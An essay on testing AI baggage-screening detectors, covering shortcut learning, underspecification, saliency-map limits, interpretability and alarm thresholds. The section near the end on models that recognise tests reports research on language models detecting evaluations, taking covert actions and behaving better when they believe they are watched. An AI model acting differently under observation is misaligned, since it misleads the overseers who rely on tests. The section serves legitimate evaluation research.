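Here d₁ is the detection rate for the first type and q₁ is the share of weapons that belong to it. The laboratory packed equal numbers of each type, so every share was one tenth. At a checkpoint, the shares depend on what passengers bring. A passenger who forgot about a pocketknife didn't choose it with the detector in mind, so the shares among forgetful passengers may stay fairly steady, and the airport could estimate them. Someone trying to get a weapon through will choose the type with the lowest detection rate if he knows which it is, and the other nine rates then make no difference.

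The classifier's track record isn't good evidence about this bag, because the record covers ten types of weapon in equal numbers and this bag doesn't come from that mix. Keeping the detection rate for each type secret makes it harder to identify the type the classifier detects poorly, but the airport can't assume that nobody will.

This can affect which detector an airport should buy. Suppose a rival catches 90% of every type. If a share q of the weapons at the checkpoint are of the weak type, the first detector catches 1 − 0.5q of all weapons, which is more than the rival catches only if q is below 20%. An airport concerned mainly with forgetful passengers might prefer the first detector, while one concerned mainly with a planned attack should prefer the rival. An airport that compared only the averages, 95% and 90%, would choose the first detector in both cases.

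To find a type that the detector often misses, testers have to report a separate detection rate for each type. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a stratified evaluation. Small samples can make it misleading. Suppose a detector catches 95% of each of ten types, and testers scan 20 bags of each. There is a 54% chance that the detector will score 85% or lower on at least one type through bad luck. Testers should therefore scan a new set of bags before they conclude that the detector is weak on a type.

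A type can also be too broad. Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) warn in *STING-BEE* that a detector trained on handguns may fail to detect rifles because their shapes differ. If testers count both as guns, a high detection rate for handguns can hide a low one for rifles. The laboratory could also ask weapons experts who did not help build the detector to look for items it misses.

### Chest X-rays and the marks of a hospital

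Sorting the results by weapon won't reveal a shortcut that is present in all the test images. The best-known evidence about shortcuts comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They used the images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to train a network to detect pneumonia, and kept the images from Indiana for an outside test.

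The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, the two hospitals it was trained on, the network's AUC was 0.931, but on the Indiana images it was only 0.815. The AUC was also lower for each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

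The pooled score was so high because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A network could therefore do well on the pooled set by recognising where an image came from. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone would score 0.861. They also trained a second network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

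This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a network can contain information about the hospital or scanner without relying on it. Another experiment by Zech and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

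| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the classifier's score rose on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and a large gap opened between that score and its score on the Indiana images. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the fall in the last column could partly be chance. The gap between the last two columns in the bottom row is too large to be chance.

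### A stronger shortcut in COVID-19 images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a network could classify the images by any consistent difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar network to see what it would learn. They took 408 positive images from a collection of publication figures and web sources, and the negative images from the NIH collection. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

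They then swapped the markers that show the patient's left or right side between one positive and one negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as much effect. This was a single pair of images, but it is direct evidence that the marker influenced the output.

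Testing a classifier at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at unfamiliar hospitals. If more men than women test positive at both the old and the new hospital, a network that partly relies on a patient's sex will score well at both.

Butts (2020), in *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI*, discusses a tuberculosis program that used the type of X-ray machine as a shortcut. He argues that even if 99% of the people scanned on a certain machine had tuberculosis, this wouldn't be a sufficient reason to diagnose the next one, and he concludes that medicine and law must not use black boxes. A reliabilist could answer that the machine is good evidence as long as the pattern holds. The stronger objection to shortcuts is that the pattern may stop holding without any change in the test score. A shortcut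 may also fail the patients who most need a diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a program that looks for drains does best on patients they have already treated. Zech and colleagues warn that it might miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department because the patients don't have drains yet.

### What recent work has found

These experiments are several years old, and newer results are mixed. One earlier network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model that had learned from both images and medical reports. They found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, but still saw signs of shortcuts in how the model's confidence changed from layer to layer. They also inspected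 five of the images and found drains in three labelled as having none, which makes the small gap hard to interpret.

Researchers have found shortcuts in other kinds of medical image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists cases from mammograms, retinal photographs and brain scans. In some, the program used cues to a patient's sex or race that people couldn't see in the image.

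*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports a more encouraging result for a model for images of tissue samples. A researcher, Zhang, altered the model's internal values so that they carried much less information about which hospital an image came from. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for recognising disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the model's success evidently didn't depend on knowing the hospital.

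### The same problem in staged bags

Sigman and colleagues suspected that their baggage detector used a shortcut like the hospital one, but based on differences between staged and real bags instead of between the two hospitals. Nine of the 14 baggage collections that Velayudhan and colleagues compare contain no harmless bags, so a supplier that trains on one of these has to get its harmless images elsewhere.

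*Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (2020), a survey, describes a dataset that combines 4,680 images of firearms, which experts had concealed for a UK government evaluation, with 67,672 harmless images from commercial screening. As in the COVID-19 data, the two classes come from different sources. A network could learn to tell the sources apart instead of detecting firearms, and a test on held-back images from the same two sources wouldn't reveal this. The survey doesn't report that any network did so. The SIXray dataset carries less of this risk because, according to *SIXray* (2019), its images with and without prohibited items came from the same group of subway stations.

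A supplier could also create the problem by merging collections. Cani and colleagues report that security inspectors staged the 8,885 images in the OPIXray collection, and that every image contains a knife or scissors. If the supplier added HiXray's airport images, which have no labelled knives, the training data would contain labelled knives only in bags that inspectors had packed.

Many baggage detectors have some protection that the chest X-ray networks lacked. They learn from boxes that people have drawn around each item, so they must locate the weapon, and a mark in the corner of the image doesn't help with that. But the mark could still affect whether a network reports anything.

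To reveal this kind of shortcut, testers need to put weapons in ordinary passengers' bags and to stage some harmless bags. With invented figures, the share of bags that set off an alarm might look like this:

| | With a weapon | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged bag** | 98% | 40% |
| **Passenger's bag** | 55% | 3% |

A laboratory that tested only staged bags with weapons and passengers' bags without them would measure a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. It would miss the 55% rate that matters at the checkpoint.

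Testers can learn more from matched pairs of scans. They scan a passenger's bag, add a pistol, and scan it again with nothing else changed. They can then remove the pistol and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the tray. D'Amour and colleagues call such comparisons contrastive evaluations. Swapping the side markers in the COVID-19 images was one example.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the images before training a detector on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that try to tell positive from negative chest X-rays by a property such as sharpness or contrast. They succeeded on one public COVID-19 collection and failed on three compiled by medical professionals. A supplier could run similar checks on its weapon images, but they would find only the shortcuts that somebody had thought of.

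A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a clue that happened to accompany the weapons in the test. A bag that contains a weapon but lacks that clue is not of the tested kind, even if it looks like the test bags to a screener.

### Equal scores, different detectors

Duede observes that training can produce many networks with equal test scores. In machine learning, D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training images and the ordinary test don't determine which of these networks the supplier gets.

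The paper illustrates the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. At the start, each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.45 and D is 4, so early case counts can't distinguish the two epidemics. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 12% at the peak of the second.

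Neural networks have millions of adjustable values instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to classify photographs, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. On ordinary test images, the networks were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they were right only 19.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst networks would be about half a point apart on the ordinary images and 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. A network's score on the ordinary images gave little or no indication of its score on the pixelated ones.

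Classifiers can also have nearly the same average score but make different errors. On photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, the networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but two networks typically gave different answers for about half of the images.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. The networks' scores varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. An airport that moves a detector to another type of scanner may face the same uncertainty about how well it will work, in addition to any general drop in performance.

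Underspecification has a different cause from the hospital shortcut. At Mount Sinai and the NIH, recognising the hospital improved the score, so training favoured networks that did it. With underspecification, two networks can score equally well even though only one uses a shortcut, and chance determines which one the supplier gets. Collecting more images of the same kind might not help, because both networks could score equally well on those too.

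If a detector's test record comes from another network, the detector's own accuracy is unknown, even if the supplier trained both networks on the same images. If the record comes from the same network, it may still not apply to a new bag, because a good score on ordinary bags is little evidence of accuracy on unusual ones.

A supplier can check for underspecification by training about ten copies with different random numbers and testing them all on difficult bags and unfamiliar scanners. If detection rates vary widely between copies, the ordinary score is a poor guide to how any one copy will behave. If the supplier then picks the best copy, a laboratory should test it again on new bags. None of the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues used baggage images, so the size of the effect in baggage screening has yet to be measured.

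### The same miss at every airport

Another problem appears only when many airports use the same detector. Suppose a weapon packed in a particular way turns up once at each of 100 airports. If each airport had an independent 95% chance of catching it, about five would miss it, and the chance that all 100 would miss it would be practically zero. But if all the airports run the same software with the same threshold, and their scanners produce the same image, they will all get the same result. With a detection rate of 95%, there is then a 5% chance that every airport misses the weapon.

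The expected number of misses is five in both cases. Independent results are worse in one respect, because at least one airport would almost certainly miss the weapon. The danger of shared software is that a miss can be repeated. If a bag gets past one airport, similar bags will probably get past the others until somebody notices and the supplier changes the software.

Human screeners' misses should vary more than those of identical detectors. Screeners differ in experience and attention, and one who overlooks a knife at the end of a shift might have seen it at the start. Their misses aren't fully independent, though, since screeners often have similar training and some items are hard for anyone to recognise. Identical detectors wouldn't always agree in practice either, because the contents of a bag shift and each scan is slightly different.

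Using different detectors at different airports might reduce the problem. In a mathematical analysis of a simple kind of network, D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks with the same average error. A small change in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, tripled its error but barely affected the other. Baggage detectors are much more complicated, and two suppliers that train on similar images may end up with similar weaknesses. Using different detectors also has a drawback, since a person who can choose an airport may choose the one with the weakest detector.

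To find out whether two detectors fail together, testers have to run both on the same bags and compare which weapons each one misses. If each catches 95 weapons out of 100, both might miss the same five, or each might miss a different five. An airport could run the same comparison with human screeners to learn how many of the detector's misses a person would have caught.

The track-record argument still holds for a single bag chosen at random, even when airports share the same failures. But 100 airports with the same software are not 100 separate safeguards. The argument also assumes that nothing suggests this bag is an exception. Once one airport discovers a miss, that assumption no longer holds for similar bags at any of the airports, so the others need to be told quickly.

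Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately deceive image detectors or alter them. A bag prepared to deceive the detector differs from the bags used in testing, and the lack of warning signs is poor evidence that a bag is ordinary, since anyone trying to deceive the detector has a reason to avoid them. If someone has altered the detector, its past results came from software that the airport no longer runs. Authorised specialists can test whether the detector can be deceived by trying to do so under controlled conditions. To detect alterations, the airport can check that the installed software is identical to the version the laboratory tested, though this won't reveal changes made before the test.

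## What understanding the model's reasoning would add

Testers have to suspect that the tray matters before they can check whether a detector reacts to it. If they could follow the network's reasoning, they might see that it was reacting to the tray without guessing first. That is a reason to want an explanation even if the airport doesn't owe the passenger one. But "explanation" can mean several things, some of which reveal very little about how the network reached its output.

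### A box, a heat map and a readable model

The mark on a screener's image, often a box, is part of the detector's output. It shows the screener where to look, but not why the detector marked that spot.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that someone applies to the network afterwards. For images it is usually a heat map, which colours each part of the picture by its estimated influence on the score. The simplest method calculates how much the score S would change if the value xᵢ of one pixel changed slightly:

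importance of pixel i = |∂S ÷ ∂xᵢ|

Some saliency methods multiply each pixel's influence on the classifier's score by the pixel's value. If a saliency map reflects what the network did, an engineer can see whether the score depended on the barrel of a pistol or the edge of the tray.

A readable model, such as a decision tree, needs no separate explanation because people can follow its calculation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the data. An inspector can trace the tests that led to any output and work out in advance which kinds of bag the model will wrongly clear.

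### Whether a heat map depends on the network

If a heat map explains a network, it should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the network's trained values with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, which left it able only to guess on new images.

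Plain gradients (the formula above) and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for the damaged networks, so they passed. Guided backpropagation, another popular method, gave nearly the same map for a random network as for a trained one. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had become random, and someone could have mistaken that map for the reasoning of a working classifier.

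*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the 2018 test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless, and passing it isn't strong evidence that the method works, since a map can change with the network without showing what the network used.

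Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that more directly. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each had it, so it was useless. The third had no watermarks. The AUC of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer went with dogs, which shows they had learned the shortcut.

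All five heat map methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, whichever set the network had trained on. If heat maps showed what a network had learned, they would have highlighted the watermark mainly for the networks that used it. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% to 3%.

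The arithmetic probably accounts for some of this, since a method that multiplies a pixel's influence by its value tends to make areas with high values look important. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pictures stored so that dark pixels had the high values. For three of the five methods, the watermark then mostly lowered the importance of the area it covered.

Metal stands out in X-ray images, so a heat map centred on a pistol could mean that the network recognised the pistol, or only that it responded to dense material. The experiment used ordinary photographs and didn't include Grad-CAM, so the effect may be smaller for some baggage detectors. Still, a supplier's heat map centred on a gun gives an airport little evidence that the detector recognises guns.

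### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

Someone also has to notice what the map shows. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images changed the output to the class linked to that shortcut more than 85% of the time.

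Heat maps pointed to the tag when it was in the image and the researchers knew to look for it, but the maps also gave the tag some importance for networks that didn't rely on it. When the image had no tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the network. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur. An engineer who examines a few dozen ordinary bags this way would also see no clear sign of a problem if none of them contained the shortcut.

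The study then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw a heat map. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the output, or the results of TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user has chosen. These are the median answers for a classifier that relied on a shortcut:

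| | No explanation | Heat map | TCAV | Influential training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not told about possible shortcuts** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Told about possible shortcuts** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The explanations made people less confident in the bad classifier, but only those who used TCAV and knew about possible shortcuts rejected it. The people who saw influential training images also gave a sound classifier a 3, so their caution didn't help them tell the two classifiers apart.

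*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Heat maps can also be more useful when many are analysed together than when each is read alone. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* had earlier compared heat maps for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans with heat maps for sex and race. Correlations between the maps showed that the disease classifiers were using sex and race, although nobody could see the cues in the scans. But the researchers had to suspect sex and race before they could make the comparison.

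*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) distinguishes a heat map, which is only a measurement, from an explanation, which is a testable claim about the network. I think this distinction is right. If an engineer concludes from heat maps that a detector reacts to the edge of the tray, they can test that claim with a matched pair of scans.

### Reading the network's internal features

Newer methods examine the values inside the network. Each layer turns an image into a long list of numbers, and a single number may respond to several unrelated things. So researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. They name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly.

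*BlueGlass* (2025) applied this to Grounding DINO, which finds objects in ordinary photographs and draws boxes around them. One feature responded strongly to hands and was linked to outputs such as "knife" and "cell phone", even in pictures where the object was absent or unclear. Training a detector to draw boxes therefore doesn't guarantee that it relies on the object itself. A baggage detector might similarly learn to report a knife because there is a chopping board in the bag.

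In that study, a person had to look through the features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced how features feed into one another and found the shortcuts in seven types of image, but other researchers had already reported shortcuts in all seven. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automated the search by looking for features that a network relies on but that rarely appear with the object in an unbiased set of pictures. This is faster, but somebody still has to supply the unbiased set.

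Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) may have made the most thorough attempt, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They returned to the chest drains that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. In their 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so the drain was a perfect shortcut. They selected the 120 internal features that best separated the two groups. An AI model then described each feature and scored how likely it was to be a false clue, without seeing any labels for drains. It flagged features for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the borders of the image.

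The researchers used these features to penalise the classifier during training whenever its output depended on them. They then measured its accuracy on the group it did worst on, out of four (with or without the disease, and with or without a drain). That accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on a balanced set of images. Several versions of the new method matched or beat 56.0% without using drain labels to find the features.

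This is progress on the problem that the participants in the 2022 study couldn't solve, though the AI model had some help. The researchers instructed it to look for medical equipment and other things that aren't evidence of the disease, and they chose the settings using images with known drain labels. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, and 56% is far too low for a hospital to use.

Another experiment by Fel and colleagues gives a reason to retest the detector after such a repair. They penalised a bird classifier for relying on the background of the picture. When the penalty stayed fixed on one internal pattern, the network came to represent the background by a different pattern, which the penalty didn't cover. Updating the penalty regularly during training reduced the problem. A supplier that used a fixed penalty to train away a tray shortcut might check the old pattern, find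 that the output no longer depended on it, and wrongly conclude that the shortcut was gone.

### Using a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well.

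Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts have used. Her case is strongest for data like this, where each number means something to a person by itself, which is hardly true of the numbers in a CT scan.

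For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might match the curve in a bag to the trigger guard of a particular pistol in the training data. These networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones on photographs of birds. The screener would learn more from such a match than from a heat map, but still wouldn't know why the network counted the two curves as similar.

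In *The Truth Behind Machine Learning and AI*, which includes a proposal for baggage screening, Kak (2019), an engineer at Purdue University, told a workshop on security technology that it was too early to rely on deep learning for critical tasks. As a small demonstration, he had given well-known networks six photographs of bicycles in the street and six of bicycles in places like repair shops or hanging on walls. The networks made mistakes on both sets but many more on the second, where one labelled a bicycle a whistle and another a turnstile. He was especially worried about an adversary who builds a single unusual weapon to exploit the network's limits.

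Kak suggested starting from what the objects are made of. A scanner that measures X-rays at two energies can estimate a material's density and its effective atomic number (roughly, the average atomic number of its elements). This works because absorption of low-energy X-rays rises steeply with atomic number, while absorption at higher energies depends mainly on density. A detector could first use these two numbers to pick out suspicious materials, then refine the result with deep learning. Kak expected this to be more robust than learning from images alone and thought simulated bags could supply the training data.

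The physical stage suits explosives better than guns and knives. An explosive is dangerous because of its material, but a kitchen knife and a steel ruler may be made of nearly the same steel. The physical stage can identify an object as steel, but in Kak's design the opaque part would have to recognise the blade. The physical stage would still help, because it could flag every large piece of metal whatever the tray looked like.

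His slides don't compare this design's accuracy with an ordinary baggage detector's, and Rudin's examples don't include baggage, so an airport can't tell from either how many extra weapons a readable detector might miss. A small loss of accuracy could be worth accepting. Suppose an opaque detector catches 95 of 100 firearms and a readable one catches 93, but the readable detector's rules show that five of the seven firearms it missed were behind objects too dense for it to analyse. The airport could send all such bags to a screener. If she found four of the five firearms, the total would rise to 97. But with a good test, the airport might have found the same weakness in the opaque detector and could then improve it in the same way.

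### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins argues that explainable machine learning would be redundant because of what he calls a catch-22. Suppose a bank's program rejects an applicant and gives as its reasons that he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. The bank can see that these are bad reasons and overrule the program. If the program accepts someone because her income is high compared with her rent, the bank can see that this is a good reason. But the bank can judge these explanations only if it already knows which considerations are acceptable, and then it could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

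He anticipates the objection that a program might use a factor nobody had thought of. Suppose a diagnostic program relies on a particular eye colour. Researchers could test whether that colour is associated with the disease and, if it is, add it to the ordinary program.

The argument is fairly convincing for loans, where the acceptable considerations are few and mostly numerical. It is much weaker for weapons. Everyone knows that the shape of a barrel is a good reason to raise an alarm and that a mark left by the scanner is a bad one, but nobody has managed to turn this knowledge into rules that recognise a gun. Judging a reason is much easier than writing a program that applies it, so a laboratory could reject a detector for relying on scanner marks without being able to build a better one by hand.

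Robbins himself later stressed that machine learning is useful because it finds patterns that people can't put into words. That undermines the catch-22 for weapons, but it leads him to a different objection. An explanation has to put the network's pattern into human terms, and people who can't understand the pattern itself can't check whether the explanation is accurate.

A laboratory can sometimes test an explanation of a detector's reasoning without understanding how the detector works internally. If the explanation is that the detector reacts to scanner marks, the laboratory can remove the marks and see whether its output changes. This wouldn't show that the explanation is complete. The detector might also rely on a texture that nobody can name, and nobody could say whether that was a good or bad reason for its decision.

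In alarm-only viewing, screeners don't view the bags that a detector clears, so Robbins's point that an explanation adds nothing ethically when people can check the output doesn't cover those bags. If an explanation suggests that the detector overlooks guns in a certain tray, investigating this could stop a gun from getting through.

For now, explanations are more useful to suppliers and laboratories than to screeners, because an engineer has time to test a suspicion about the model on hundreds of bags. A heat map of the one bag in front of a screener may show her only that it contains metal.

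### Models that recognise a test

An airport can learn a lot from testing a baggage detector without understanding it, partly because the network computes the same function in the laboratory and at the checkpoint. Once training has fixed the network's parameters, the score depends only on the image. The test can still mislead if checkpoint images differ from test images, but testers can look for such differences and measure their effect.

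A company might instead offer a general-purpose AI model as a screener. The airport would give it a scan and written instructions to look for weapons. Its values may be fixed too, but its behaviour can depend on anything in its input, including the instructions and any signs that it is being tested. If it works more carefully when it finds such signs, it will perform better in tests than at the checkpoint.

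In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, measured how often models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that a task required. Anti-scheming training cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

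Later that year, Anthropic tried a similar experiment on the internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed features connected with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. Looking inside the model revealed something an ordinary test would have missed.

None of these experiments involved baggage, and a scan of a suitcase may offer few clues that it is part of a test. But 59 bags in a row with a pistol in each would be a strong clue to a model that could remember the earlier bags. The airport can use a perfect score to infer a detection rate for passengers' bags only if the model handles them the same way as test bags. Before accepting a test result, the airport should ask the supplier whether the product is a fixed image classifier or a general-purpose model, and whether anything besides the image can affect its output.

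## Choosing the threshold and reading alarms and clears

Suppose the invented airport has bought a fixed image classifier, and good tests support its detection rate of 95% and its false-alarm rate of 3%. A screener can't work out from these rates alone how likely the bag in front of her is to contain a firearm. After an alarm, she needs to know what share of the bags that trigger alarms contain firearms.

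### One alarm in 3,160

The simplest way to find that share is to count an average day's bags. The airport screens 20,000 bags a day, and one in 100,000 holds a firearm, or 0.2 firearms a day.

| Average day | Alarms | Clears |
|---|---|---|
| **Bags with a firearm** | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| **Harmless bags** | 600 | 19,400 |

About one alarm in 3,160 is correct. The detector misses one firearm every 100 days on average. It clears about 1.94 million bags in that time, so about one cleared bag in 1.9 million contains a firearm.

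Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the rates. If p is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

chance that a bag with an alarm holds a firearm = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here pd is the share of all bags that produce a correct alarm, and (1 − p)f is the share that produce a false one.

Writing the rule in odds separates what the detector contributes from what was true before the scan:

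odds after an alarm = odds before the scan × (d ÷ f)

For this detector, d ÷ f is about 32, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a firearm by about 32. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at about one in 100,000, so a firearm is still unlikely. A clear multiplies the starting odds by (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f), or about 1/19, which lowers them to about one in 1.9 million. Most of that low figure comes from how few passengers carry firearms. If the airport switched the detector off and let every bag through, only about one bag in 100,000 would hide a firearm.

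### If firearms were ten times as common

Now suppose that one bag in 10,000 holds a firearm. The airport gets two firearms a day, and the detector alarms on an average of 1.9 of them. There are still about 600 false alarms a day, so one alarm in 317 is correct. The detector misses a firearm every ten days, and about one cleared bag in 194,000 contains one. With the same software, an alarm is now about ten times as likely to be correct, and a clear is about ten times as likely to be wrong.

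For this reason, an airport can't use a supplier's figure for the share of alarms that are correct. A supplier could truthfully report that 97% of this detector's alarms were correct in a laboratory test where half the bags held firearms. The share would be much lower at a checkpoint, where firearms are far rarer.

### What an alarm justifies

At the hypothetical airport, 3,159 of every 3,160 people whose bags set off an alarm have no firearm. Staff can open a bag and check it in a few minutes, so accusing someone because of the alarm alone would gain almost nothing and would nearly always be wrong. An alarm alone would make a firearm more likely than not only if more than about one in 33 screened bags held one.

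Staff can build up evidence in steps. Suppose a screener looks at the image after each alarm, sends 95% of the bags with firearms to the search table, and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. Her decision to search multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, so about one bag in 333 at the search table holds a firearm. Her rates have to come from bags with alarms, because an object that confuses the detector may confuse her too.

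The number of hand searches falls from 600 a day to 60, but she also dismisses a few real firearms. Together, she and the detector catch about 90% of firearms, and the checkpoint misses one every 51 days instead of every 100. To avoid those extra misses, the airport has to open every bag that sets off an alarm.

### The cost rule

Whether 600 searches a day are worthwhile depends on how bad a search is compared with a miss. Let q be the chance that a particular bag holds a firearm, given everything staff know about it. Let S measure how bad it is to search a harmless bag, including the loss of the passenger's time, and let M measure how bad it is to let a firearm through.

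If staff search the bag, the expected cost is (1 − q)S, because the search is wasted only if the bag is harmless. If they let it go, the expected cost is qM. Searching is better when

qM > (1 − q)S, or q > S ÷ (S + M)

A search takes staff time even when it finds a firearm. Counting that time changes the right-hand side to S ÷ M, which is almost the same number when a miss is thousands of times worse than a search.

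To use the rule, the airport has to choose the ratio of the two costs, but it doesn't have to put a price on a life. If it considers a miss as bad as 100,000 searches, it should search any bag with more than one chance in 100,001 of holding a firearm. M is an average. A forgotten pistol that stays in a bag for the whole flight does much less harm than one that somebody uses, and the airport may have only a vague idea of how many firearms are of each kind.

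### The bag at the threshold

The average alarm at the invented airport has one chance in 3,160 of being correct, which easily passes that test. We can't conclude from this average that the threshold is low enough, or that the airport should lower it further, because moving the threshold affects only bags with scores near it. A bag that barely reaches the threshold is usually less likely to hold a firearm than one that scores far above it.

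Suppose the airport can choose between three thresholds, with these invented rates:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | One miss every | Extra false alarms per extra firearm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 0.5% | 100 | 33 days | |
| Middle | 95% | 3% | 600 | 100 days | 25,000 |
| Low | 99% | 15% | 3,000 | 500 days | 300,000 |

The last column compares each threshold with the one above it. Moving from high to middle adds 500 false alarms a day and finds one more firearm every 50 days, which is 25,000 searches for each extra firearm. Moving from middle to low adds 2,400 false alarms a day and finds one more firearm every 125 days, which is 300,000 searches for each. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 searches, only the first change is worth making.

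An airport that looked only at the average across all alarms would choose the wrong threshold. At the low threshold, about one alarm in 15,150 is correct, which is well above one in 100,001. High-scoring bags raise that average, so it doesn't show that the extra searches find almost nothing. If the threshold can be set in finer steps, the best one is the score at which a bag's chance of holding a firearm is S ÷ (S + M).

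An airport that chooses the middle threshold implicitly treats one miss as being as bad as 25,000 to 300,000 searches, even if nobody there discussed a number. If the airport wrote its number down, a regulator could at least challenge it.

The best threshold also depends on prevalence. If firearms became ten times as common, finding each extra firearm would take a tenth as many searches, or 30,000 for the move from the middle threshold to the low one. The airport would then have good reason to lower the threshold, but it would first need test results for the new setting.

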